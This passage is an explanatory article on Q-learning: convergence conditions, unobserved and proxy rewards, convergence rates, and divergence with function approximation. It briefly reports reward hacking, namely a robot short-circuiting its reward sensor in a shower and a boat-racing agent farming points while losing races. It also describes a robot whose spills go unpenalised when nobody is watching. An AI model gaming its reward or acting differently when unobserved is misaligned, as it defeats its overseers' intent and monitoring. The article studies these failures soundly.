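# Q-learning with hidden rewards: when it converges and why it can fail afterwards

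## What does Q-learning learn, and how can a reward be hidden from it?

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward it receives after each action. For every situation and available action, it estimates how much reward will follow, and it corrects that estimate each time it tries the action. It needs no model of the world in advance. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the estimates converge to the correct values under certain conditions. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported a version called the deep Q-network, or DQN, which computes the estimates with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. It played 49 Atari video games at about the level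 of a professional games tester.

Two of the proof's conditions are that the learner receives the reward for every action and that the situation, as the learner perceives it, determines the probabilities of what happens next. These are easy to overlook because textbook problems satisfy them automatically, but neither is safe to assume in other problems. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, observe that in many real-world settings the learner cannot always see the rewards.

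### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process. For a household robot, a state *s* is a situation it can be in, such as "kitchen, dirty dishes", and an action *a* is something it can do there, such as "wash" or "leave". Transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Each action produces a reward *r*, a single number whose average depends only on the state and the action. Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity.

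A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the learner takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. In symbols, with r̄(*s*, *a*) for the average immediate reward:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of washing the dishes now is the average reward for washing, plus the discounted value of the best action in each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability. Q* appears on both sides of this equation, but only one set of values satisfies it. Someone who knew *P* and r̄ could compute those values directly by dynamic programming, the classical method for solving such equations, but a Q-learner starts out knowing neither.

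It also needs neither of them in order to act, once it has the Q-values. In each state it can pick the action with the highest one. That rule is the greedy policy, and if the Q-values are the correct ones the greedy policy is optimal. (Two actions may tie, so there can be several optimal policies. There is only ever one correct set of Q-values.)

### The update

The learner begins with arbitrary estimates Q(*s*, *a*), one per cell of a table. At each step it observes its state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new state *s′*, and changes one cell:

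$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, as estimated by the current table. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the target that the update closes.

Suppose the robot is in "kitchen, dirty dishes" and its current estimate for "wash" is 2.0. It washes, receives a reward of 1, and ends up in "kitchen, clean dishes", where the table holds 4.0 for "put away" and 3.0 for "leave". With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, and the new estimate for "wash" is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.26. Every other cell stays the same. If the same target came up ten times in a row, the estimate would reach about 3.69, still below 4.6. In a real run the target also changes,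 because the 4.0 is itself an estimate.

A learner that always took the greedy action could get stuck very early. If all estimates start at zero and "leave" happens to earn something on the first try, "leave" has the highest estimate from then on, and the robot never finds out what washing is worth. The behaviour policy, which is the rule that chooses actions while the learner collects data, therefore has to include some exploration. The simplest method is ε-greedy, which picks an action at random with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it picks the greedy action 95% of the time and the other action 5%.

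The behaviour policy and the greedy policy are therefore distinct, and the update keeps them separate because its target uses the value of the best action in the new state, whether or not the robot goes on to take it. Singh et al. call such algorithms off-policy, meaning that they may update their estimates using hypothetical actions and so can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. The robot can act at random and still learn the values of behaving well. To behave well itself, it must eventually stop acting at random, which is why Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, ask for exploration that keeps trying every action but becomes greedy in the limit.

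### Where the update leans on the Markov property

A state description has the Markov property if, once you know the current state and the action, knowing how the learner got there would not improve your prediction of the next state or the reward. Whether the property holds depends more on the description than on the process being described. Almost any process becomes Markov if the state includes enough of what has happened, and stops being Markov if the state leaves out something that matters.

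The update relies on the property in two places. First, it blends the rewards *r* from every visit to a cell into one running average, which predicts the reward on the next visit well only if all the visits draw from the same distribution. Second, it uses max Q(*s′*, *a′*), a single number looked up from the new state alone, to represent the entire future. Suppose washing up sometimes drains the robot's battery, a robot with a flat battery drops the plates when it puts them away, and the state description omits the charge. The 4.0 for "put away" then averages the times the robot stores the plates safely with the times it breaks them. The update passes the same 4.0 back to "wash" whether or not that wash emptied the battery, and nothing in the calculation detects the error.

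### Three ways to hide a reward

The update takes only the states and *r* from the world. Everything else in the formula is a setting or an entry in the learner's own table. It helps to call the reward by which people judge the behaviour the "true reward", because *r* can differ from it in more than one way.

**The reward may go unreported.** *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its feedback from the homeowner and from smart sensors. The robot spills water while the owner is out. The spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner in the room, but the robot receives no number. The monitor, the process that decides when the learner sees its reward, sends only the symbol ⊥, meaning "reward not shown". In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor who gives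 the rewards walks away, and the task does not change, because the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present. The goal is still to maximize the sum of all true rewards, including those behind a ⊥. But the update cannot add a missing number to 0.9 × 4.0, so a programmer has to decide what it does when it receives ⊥.

**The number may arrive, and be honest, but depend on a hidden variable.** Let the robot also water a plant. Watering earns +1 if the soil is dry and −1 if it is wet, doing nothing earns 0, and the camera cannot see the soil. Say the soil is dry on seven days out of ten, whatever the robot did before. The robot gets its correct reward every single time, and the average for "water" comes to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. That beats 0, so the greedy policy is to water every day. Someone who could put a finger in the pot would water only on the dry days and average 0.7. No reward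 is missing here. What is missing is the fact about the world that would explain why the same action in what looks like the same state pays +1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday. (If the robot's own watering changed the odds of wet soil, the 0.4 would itself shift with the robot's policy, which is a nastier situation.)

**The learner may receive a proxy reward**, which stands in for the true reward and can differ from it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor give its maximum reading. The true reward for standing there is presumably close to zero. They model such errors with a corruption function, which takes the true reward in a state and returns the reward the learner observes. The two are equal in most states, but in the shower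 the function returns 1 regardless of the true reward. They also cite a real case, in which Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

A proxy in this sense is worse than a noisy reward. If a true reward of 1 shows up as 0 half the time and as 2 the other half, the running average in the table still settles around 1, and Q-learning copes. The shower reading is wrong in the same direction on every visit, and averaging does not help with that at all. (The literature on monitors uses "proxy reward" more broadly, for whatever the monitor passes on, ⊥ included. The narrower sense is the one that separates the cases.)

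The three can occur together. A homeowner can be out on Monday and mistaken on Tuesday, and Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that problems in which both the rewards and the states are partly hidden can be formalised. It is still useful to separate the three because they affect the data differently. An unreported reward is recorded as ⊥, so it can be counted. A hidden variable adds scatter to the rewards, which looks much like ordinary randomness. A consistent proxy may leave no trace, because the shower robot's data are exactly what it would collect if showers really did deserve a high reward.

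### Sparse and delayed rewards are something else

Hidden rewards are different from sparse rewards. A reward is *sparse* if it is nearly always zero, as in a maze where only the exit gives a nonzero reward. Learning is slow because most steps carry little information, but the learner sees every reward, and a zero enters the update like any other number and pulls the estimate towards the truth. When the learner sees ⊥, it has no measurement of the reward, which could be −10.

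*Beyond Optimism* gives an example in which a hidden reward misleads a learner even when the other rewards are visible and informative. A corridor has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end, and the learner sees a coin's reward only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. In the first version, the empty cells give zero reward, so rewards are sparse. The paper then replaces those zeros with visible penalties that grow with the distance from the large coin, so that every step carries useful information. A learner that starts with high estimates everywhere and always follows the highest one still goes for the small coin, because it is closer and nothing ever corrects the estimate for it.

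A *delayed* reward comes some steps after the action that earned it. Watkins designed Q-learning for such rewards in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The max term in the target carries the value of a later reward back one step per update, from the exit of the maze to the cell before it, then to the cell before that.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues reject the suggestion that the spilled water can also be treated as a delayed reward, one that arrives when the owner comes home, finds a wet floor and complains. I think they have good reason to reject it.

 

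The owner's complaint would have to apply to an action taken many steps earlier, so either the reward is no longer Markov or the state has to record a long stretch of history. The water may also dry before the owner returns, or the robot may spill only where nobody looks. In either case, the robot never receives the negative reward, even though it wet the floor.

### What "it has converged" can mean

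In Watkins and Dayan's theorem, convergence means that every estimate in the table approaches the correct Q-value with probability 1 as the number of updates goes to infinity. People can observe only finitely many updates, so they see apparent convergence, in which the Q-values, the greedy policy or the measured return have visibly stopped changing, whether or not they are near their limit. An observer who reports that a learner "has converged" could mean that any of these three has stopped changing.

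*Stable Q-values* means the entries in the table barely change from one update to the next. This can happen because they are right, but also because the step size is tiny. With α = 0.001, the worked update above would have changed the estimate for "wash" by 0.0026 instead of 0.26, even though the error to correct is the same. Entries also stay the same if the learner no longer visits them, or if the programmer skips their update whenever the reward is ⊥.

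A greedy policy is *stable* when the highest-valued action in each state stays the same, even if the Q-values drift. If one action's value stays at 5.0 while another's rises from 4.0 by 0.001 per visit, the greedy choice stays the same for a thousand visits and then switches. With neural networks, even short-term stability is hard to achieve. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that when DQN is trained on Atari games, a typical set-up, the greedy action changes in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. They think the most likely cause is deep learning with high-variance updates. The greedy policy of such a system may take a long time to settle in every state.

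*A stable return* means that the total reward per episode, or per stretch of time, has levelled off. This is the easiest thing to plot and probably what most people have in mind, but it is the weakest evidence of the three. The return reflects only the states that the learner visits, and during training it measures the behaviour policy, including its random actions. More importantly, it usually counts only the rewards that the learner was shown. For example, the boat circling its lagoon has a high, steady score, and the return of a robot that spills water only when its owner is out includes no penalty for the spills.

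When the environment and the exploration rate are fixed, Q-values that have stopped changing imply a fixed greedy policy, except where actions are tied, and a fixed greedy policy implies a steady expected return. But the return can be flat while the policy is still changing in states the learner rarely enters, and the policy can be fixed while two Q-values are slowly getting closer together.

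## When does tabular Q-learning converge if every reward is seen?

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, in which the learner keeps one estimate per cell of a table. Every Q(*s*, *a*) then tends to Q*(*s*, *a*) with probability 1, provided that:

- the rewards are bounded, so that none is ever larger in size than some fixed number;
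- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … on successive visits to a cell add up to infinity, while their squares add up to something finite.

The theorem also takes for granted the Markov property and a visible reward after every action.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that infinitely many visits is a strong requirement, but they point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, since rewards and transitions are random and a finite sample can always be misleading. The theorem does not require each step in the data to start where the previous one ended, so one step may end in the kitchen and the next may start in the hall.

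The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meet the third condition because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. The step sizes 1/*n*^0.8 also meet it. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, and 1/*n*² violates the condition on the sum.

Two later proofs make the purpose of each condition clearer. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) and *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh) both treat Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of solving an equation when every evaluation of it has a random error.

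### The Bellman operator is a contraction

The Bellman operator T turns any table Q into a new table, TQ, by putting the entries of Q in place of Q* on the right-hand side of the equation for Q*. Q* is the fixed point of T, the table that T leaves unchanged.

Now take two tables that differ by at most 5 in any cell, and apply T to both. The rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel. In each next state the highest entries of the two tables differ by at most 5, because raising or lowering every entry by up to 5 cannot move the highest one by more than that. Averaging over the next states cannot widen the gap either. Then γ = 0.9 multiplies it, and at most 4.5 is left. In general,

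$$\lVert TQ - TQ' \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert Q - Q' \rVert$$

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest difference in any cell. A map that brings points closer together in this way is a contraction. If one of the two tables is Q* itself, the inequality means that each application of T cuts the worst error by a factor of at least γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications cut it to less than a tenth.

This part of the proof uses only the discounting, not any data. It is why dynamic programming works for someone who knows *P* and r̄.

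(Without discounting, T need not be a contraction. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to undiscounted problems in which every policy ends up in an absorbing goal state. Tsitsiklis also allows policies that never get there, such as a route planner's policy of driving round a cycle forever, if such policies have infinite expected cost from some starting state and the estimates stay bounded.)

### Each update is a noisy version of the operator

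A Q-learner cannot compute TQ. It has one reward and one next state, and it builds its target from those. The difference between that target and the value that T would give is noise:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[(TQ_t)(s,a) + w_t\right]$$

Suppose that washing the dishes always earns 1, and leads to "clean dishes" (best value 4.0) 80% of the time and to "blocked sink" (best value 1.0) 20% of the time. T would give "wash" the value 1 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 4.06. The learner instead gets a target of 4.6 when the dishes end up clean (noise +0.54) and 1.9 when the sink blocks (noise −2.16). Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the noise averages to zero.

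That cancellation is the step that needs visible rewards and the Markov property. Jaakkola and colleagues express this requirement by calling the target an "observable quantity" that is an unbiased estimate of the dynamic-programming update. Tsitsiklis requires the noise to have mean zero given the whole history so far, a stronger condition than averaging to zero over the long run.

If the learner receives ⊥ in place of the reward, it has no target to average. If a hidden variable affects the reward, the proof depends on whether the past helps to predict that variable. In the plant example, the soil was dry on seven days out of ten whatever had happened before, so the noise still has mean zero and the estimates converge to the correct value for a robot that cannot see the soil, which is 0.4 if tomorrow's value is ignored. If wet soil instead stays wet for several days, a −1 yesterday makes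 a −1 today more likely, the noise after a wet day has a negative mean, and this step of the proof fails. Whether the estimates still converge in that case, and to what, is a separate problem. With a proxy reward, the proof still works as long as the false reading is bounded and depends only on the state and the action, and the estimates converge to the Q-values of a world in which that reading is the true reward.

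### The noise averages out while the error shrinks

With step size 1/*n*, a cell's estimate is the average of all its targets so far. If the expected target stayed fixed, the noise would average out by the law of large numbers. The conditions on the two sums in the theorem extend this to other step sizes, and each condition serves a different purpose.

The step sizes must sum to infinity so that the effect of the starting values shrinks to zero. After *n* updates, the fraction of the initial error that remains is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)⋯(1 − αₙ). With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, whose sum is finite, this product tends to one half, so half of the initial error stays in the table however much data arrives.

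Requiring the squared step sizes to have a finite sum removes the noise from the estimate. With a constant step size of 0.1, the influence of the initial estimate fades quickly, but each new target keeps moving the estimate, and the standard deviation of these fluctuations stays at about 23% of that of a single target. Programmers often choose a constant step size anyway so that the estimates can follow a changing environment, but the theorem does not then apply.

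The expected target itself changes, because it depends on the other cells, which are changing too. Tsitsiklis deals with this in stages. Suppose that from some time on, no cell has an error larger than *D*. By the contraction, the expected target of every cell is then within γ*D* of the correct value. Each cell drifts towards its expected target, because its step sizes have an infinite sum and it receives infinitely many updates. Meanwhile, the accumulated noise falls below any positive level. Eventually, every error stays below a bound slightly larger than γ*D*. With γ = 0.9, this bound could be 0.918*D*. Repeating the argument multiplies the bound by 0.918 each time, so the bounds go to zero.

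Finiteness matters here because each stage has to wait for the slowest cell. With finitely many cells there is a slowest one.

The first *D* comes from the bound on rewards. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.9, estimates that start between −10 and 10 stay in that range, because a target is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in size. Tsitsiklis allows arbitrarily large individual rewards as long as their variance is finite, as do Jaakkola and colleagues, but it then takes a longer argument to show that the estimates remain bounded.

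Older results on stochastic approximation did not cover Q-learning because they mostly used smooth measures of distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences. The Bellman operator of a discounted problem is a contraction only when distance is the largest difference in any cell of the table. Both later papers therefore had to extend the general theory before applying it.

Tsitsiklis also found a gap in the 1992 proof, which implicitly assumes that the step sizes are fixed in advance. In the formal set-up, a cell has step size zero whenever the learner does not visit it, so fixing the step sizes also fixes the visits. This excludes a learner that chooses its next action based on its current Q-values, which is how nearly everyone uses the algorithm. His own proof allows the choice of action to depend on the past in any way, as long as the learner makes it before seeing the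 next reward and state.

### The original proof as a card game

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary deck of cards rather than contractions. Each experience has a card that lists its state, action, next state, reward and step size. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card holds the initial Q-values.

A player who is in state *s* and chooses action *a* searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on the card. If the coin lands tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards beneath it. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial Q-value, and the game ends.

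The learner's Q-values after *n* experiences are exactly the optimal values of this game with *n* cards. This is because the update rule gives the newest experience weight α and the old value weight 1 − α, just as the coin toss uses the newest card with probability α and otherwise ignores it. The rest of the proof shows that the game becomes more like the real world as the deck grows. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, a player who starts high in a tall deck will almost never reach the early cards within a given number of moves. The infinite sum and the finite sum of squares together make the average reward and the transition frequencies in the game approach the true ones.

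The card game also shows the two unstated assumptions. The first is that every reward is seen, since a player cannot receive a reward from a card on which it is blank. The second is that the learner can tell different states apart. If the cards marked "water the plant" come from both dry and wet days without distinction, the player draws from a mixture, and only the order of the deck gives any indication of which cards came from which kind of day.

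### Values can converge while behaviour does not

Q-learning is off-policy, so the theorem holds even for a robot that acts at random forever, in any world where it can keep returning to every state. Singh et al. note that a convergence proof for on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the actions they take, has to specify the exploration in more detail.

If the values converge, the *greedy* policy becomes optimal after a finite number of updates, even though the values themselves need infinitely many. Suppose that in every state the best action is worth at least 0.5 more than the runner-up. Once every error stays below 0.25, no inferior action can have the highest estimate, so the greedy policy remains optimal. The number of updates required depends on this gap, which the learner does not know. Before the policy becomes optimal, if every error is at most *d*, it falls short of the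 optimal discounted return by at most 2*d*/(1 − γ), which is 20*d* for γ = 0.9.

Researchers call a behaviour policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if its probability of exploring approaches zero but it still tries every action infinitely often. A policy can do this by exploring with probability 1/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner tries each action infinitely often provided that it keeps returning to the state. With 1/*n*² instead, the expected total number of exploratory choices in that state is only about 1.64, so the learner could easily settle on the wrong action and never test another.

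Even the safe schedule explores very little. In the first million visits to a state, exploration with probability 1/*n* produces about 14 random choices. If there are two actions, about seven of those choices select the action that is not currently greedy. The theorem still applies because this number grows without limit, but someone looking at a million visits may not realise that the estimate for one of the two actions rests on about seven of them.

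Under the rule that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling propose, the learner heads for the state-action pair it has visited least whenever the logarithm of the time step, divided by that pair's number of visits, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1 requires about 14 visits to the least-visited pair by the millionth step. This spreads visits more evenly than random exploration because the learner deliberately travels to rarely visited pairs, but the required number of visits again grows logarithmically.

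### How long it takes

The theorem has no deadline in it. The simplest possible example shows how much that can matter.

Take one state, one action that always leads back to it, a constant reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The correct Q-value is 10. There is no noise, nothing is hidden, and there is nothing to explore. Start the estimate at 0 and use the step size 1/*t* on update *t*. The target is 1 + 0.9Q, so the update adds (1/*t*)(1 − 0.1Q), which is 0.1/*t* times the remaining error. The error after *t* updates is therefore

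$$10\left(1-\tfrac{0.1}{1}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{0.1}{t}\right) \approx 9.36\; t^{-0.1}$$

| Updates | Estimate (correct value: 10) | Share of the error left | Change made by the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.60 | 74% | 0.075 |
| 100 | 4.10 | 59% | 0.0059 |
| 10,000 | 6.27 | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.65 | 24% | 0.00000024 |

Halving the error takes 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as many updates. Getting within 1% of the correct value would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ updates.

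The reason is that a step size of 1/*t* gives old and new targets the same weight. That is ideal for averaging rewards, where old samples are as good as new ones. But these targets also include the learner's earlier estimates, which were too low and never drop out of the average.

Convergence becomes much slower as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, halving the error in this example multiplies the number of updates by 2¹⁰⁰. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove that this is a general feature of the 1/*t* step size. The time it needs can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and they give a simple example showing that a better analysis could not remove the exponential. For step sizes 1/*t*^ω with ω between ½ and 1, they prove that the dependence is only polynomial. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, ω = 0.8 gets the error below a quarter of its initial size after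 about 640 updates, while 1/*t* needs about 540,000. After a million updates, ω = 0.8 leaves 0.06% of the initial error. The larger steps also make the estimate noisier. If the rewards had a standard deviation of 1, the estimate after a million updates would still fluctuate by about 0.01, but this is far smaller than the error of 2.35 that 1/*t* leaves.

Uneven exploration also slows convergence. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari assumes that each update uses a state-action pair drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with a step size of one over the number of visits to that pair. He shows that for γ above ½ the error shrinks at least as fast as *t* to the power −*R*(1 − γ), where *R* is the frequency of the rarest pair divided by that of the most common, as long as *R*(1 − γ) is below ½. With γ = 0.9 and equal frequencies, this gives the exponent −0.1 of the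 example. If the rarest pair comes up a tenth as often as the most common, the exponent is −0.01, and the bound takes 10¹⁰⁰ updates to fall to a tenth. The true error may fall faster, as Szepesvari says his bound is not strict. He also notes that his result does not cover a learner that becomes greedy in the limit, because the frequency of its inferior actions goes to zero, and so does *R*. Many newer finite-time analyses also assume a fixed behaviour policy.

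Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, had already asked what one can guarantee after a finite number of actions, and how Q-learning compares with "indirect" methods, which first estimate *P* and r̄ from the data and then plan with them. The intuitive argument for indirect methods is that Q-learning, as Tsitsiklis remarks, uses each piece of information once and then discards it. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) reports a gap between standard Q-learning and an optimal indirect method. Both statements concern the synchronous version, in which a simulator supplies one new sample for every cell of the table in each round.

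Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) determined the size of that gap in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* To bring every estimate within δ of the correct value, synchronous Q-learning with well-chosen step sizes needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\delta^2}$$

samples, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The minimax lower bound, which is the number that *any* method needs on the hardest problems, has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁴. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and constants, Q-learning therefore needs 10 times as many samples as the best method when γ = 0.9, and 100 times as many when γ = 0.99. The culprit is the max in the target. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the update passes the excess on. With only one action there is nothing to maximise over, and the gap disappears.

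These polynomial rates do not contradict the table above, because "well-chosen" excludes the plain 1/*t*. A small change to 1/*t* is enough to get a polynomial rate. For example, the step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)*t*) is a linear rule rescaled using the discount factor, of the kind that *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* analyses. In the one-state example, it leaves exactly 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of the error, or about 0.001% after a million updates. It satisfies the same two sum conditions as 1/*t*, so the 1992 theorem guarantees convergence for both but does not distinguish their speeds.

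### Why a plateau proves little

Suppose training of the 1/*t* learner stops once the estimate has moved by less than 0.01 in the last 10,000 updates. The run would end after roughly 270,000 updates, with the estimate at about 7.3 when the true value is 10. A stricter threshold would end the run later but still too early, because the steps shrink much faster than the error.

The wrong value does no harm in this example because there is only one action to choose. If we add a second action that gives a single reward of 8 and ends the task, the correct choice is to stay, which is worth 10. But a learner that estimates 7.65 for staying and 8 for leaving will prefer to leave, and someone looking at a plot of either estimate would see no sign that this preference is temporary.

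The gap between the target and the estimate is a better thing to watch than the movement of the estimate. After a million updates the next target is 1 + 0.9 × 7.65 = 7.885, which is 0.235 above the estimate. The update hides this by multiplying it by a millionth. From the contraction it follows that

$$\lVert Q - Q^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert TQ - Q \rVert}{1-\gamma}$$

so a gap of 0.235 allows an error of up to 2.35, which here is exactly the error. With random rewards a single gap consists mostly of noise, and one has to hold the table fixed and average many targets for each cell. The bound also depends on the worst cell, so the average has to include the actions that the behaviour policy has almost stopped trying.

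## What remains of the guarantee when Q-values are approximated?

A robot with a camera rarely gets the same image twice, so most cells in a table of Q-values would never receive an update. Function approximation avoids this by computing all the Q-values from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each update then changes the estimates for many state-action pairs at once, including pairs the learner has never tried. The convergence proof for tables no longer applies, even though this section assumes that the learner sees every reward and that the states are Markov.

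In the simplest case the approximation is linear. The programmer describes each state-action pair by a list of *d* numbers, its features φ(*s*, *a*), and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

$$Q_w(s,a) = w_1\varphi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d\varphi_d(s,a)$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\right]\varphi(s,a)$$

The term in square brackets is still the gap between the target and the estimate, and each weight changes in proportion to its feature. A table is the special case with one feature per cell, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 in all others. A deep Q-network in effect learns the features as well as the weights.

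### A contraction followed by a projection

Suppose a robot moves between a left room and a right room. Its two actions, "go left" and "go right", each take it to the named room, or keep it there if it is already in that room. All rewards are zero, so every correct Q-value is zero. The learner has a single weight *w*. It estimates the value of going right as *w* in the left room and 2*w* in the right room, and the value of going left as 0 in both. All four estimates are correct when *w* = 0.

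At *w* = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator replaces both with 1.8, because going right leads to the right room, where the best estimate is 2. The largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction property guarantees. But no value of *w* gives 1.8 in both rooms, so the learner uses the closest fit. If both rooms are equally common in the data, the *w* with the smallest squared error is 1.08. The new estimates are 1.08 and 2.16, both further from zero than the old ones.

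Replacing a set of Q-values with the nearest representable set is a projection. This step never increases the average squared error, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. The Bellman operator never increases the largest error over all state-action pairs. But each step can increase the error that the other keeps from growing, so the two together are not guaranteed to bring the estimates closer to the true Q-values.

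Q-learning does the same thing in small noisy steps. If the robot picks its actions by tossing a coin, each combination of room and action makes up a quarter of the data. Going right from the left room has a target of 1.8*w* and an estimate of *w*, so the update raises *w* by 0.8α*w*. Going right in the right room has the same target but an estimate of 2*w*, and the feature there is 2, so the update lowers *w* by 0.4α*w*. Going left doesn't change *w*. With α = 0.1, a positive *w* grows by about 1% per step on average, and after a thousand steps it is typically in the thousands. Shrinking the step sizes as the tabular theorem requires would slow the growth but not stop it.

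Researchers call the combination behind this the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping (building targets from the learner's own estimates) and off-policy data. Removing any one of them would prevent the failure in this example. Q-learning with a table would converge, and so would a learner that used the rewards actually received as its target, since they are all zero. If the robot mostly followed its own greedy policy, it would spend nearly all its time in the right room, where the updates push *w* down. *w* grows only if more than a third of the "go right" data come from the left room.

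Leemon Baird published the best-known example of this kind in *Residual Algorithms* (1995). In its textbook form it has seven states, zero rewards everywhere and eight weights, more than enough to represent the correct values. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, but the behaviour policy visits all seven equally often. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if exact expected updates replace the random samples.

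Besides causing divergence, approximation can leave no weight at which the average update is zero, or more than one. If the two-room robot still tosses a coin but gets a reward of 1 whenever it goes right, the average update is positive for every *w*, so there is no value at which learning could settle. If the reward is −1 instead, the average update is zero at *w* = −0.6, which attracts nearby weights, and at *w* = 7.5, which repels them. A learner that starts above 7.5 diverges. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that these are the two possible failures for a learner with one weight, non-negative features and a fixed behaviour policy, and produce both in a problem where the state is a continuous random variable.

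### A sufficient condition that excludes most problems

What the learner would like to reach is a solution of the projected Bellman equation, a set of weights whose Q-values come back unchanged after the Bellman operator and the projection. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give conditions under which linear Q-learning converges to one with probability 1. The behaviour policy must be fixed, give every action a positive probability, and produce a process that quickly forgets where it started. The features must be bounded and none may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must satisfy the usual two conditions. In the corrected version of the paper, the condition that does the work is that, for some η > 0 and all weights *w*,

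$$\Sigma_\pi \;\ge\; 2(1+\eta)\,\gamma^2\,\Sigma^*_\pi(w)$$

Σ_π is the average of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs in the data. Σ*_π(*w*) is the same average with the action in each state replaced by the greedy action for *w*. The inequality holds when every change to the weights has a large enough effect on the estimates for the actions the robot takes, relative to its effect on the estimates used in the targets. In that case, any two trajectories of the averaged learning process approach each other, so they all end at the same point.

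In the two-room example, Σ_π is 1.25 and the right-hand side is at least 4.05 for positive *w*, so the condition correctly fails. It also fails for many learners that converge. For an ordinary table with two actions per state, even a uniformly random behaviour policy satisfies it only if γ is below 0.5, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. Melo and colleagues concede that the condition "will seldom be met in practice" and stress that it is sufficient rather than necessary. The theorem also does not guarantee a good limit, since a fixed point of the projected equation may be useless if the features cannot represent anything close to Q*.

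### Linear Q-learning need not diverge

For nearly thirty years, researchers usually took Baird's example to show that linear Q-learning can diverge. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that it does not diverge with a suitable behaviour policy. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate of convergence to a bounded set. Both results apply to the unmodified algorithm. Baird's example is still correct, but its behaviour policy does not depend on the estimates, whereas the policy in these theorems follows them closely.

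That policy picks a uniformly random action with probability ε. Otherwise it picks action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(\kappa_w\, Q_w(s,a)\big), \qquad \kappa_w = \begin{cases}\kappa_0/\lVert w\rVert & \text{if } \lVert w\rVert \ge 1\\ \kappa_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

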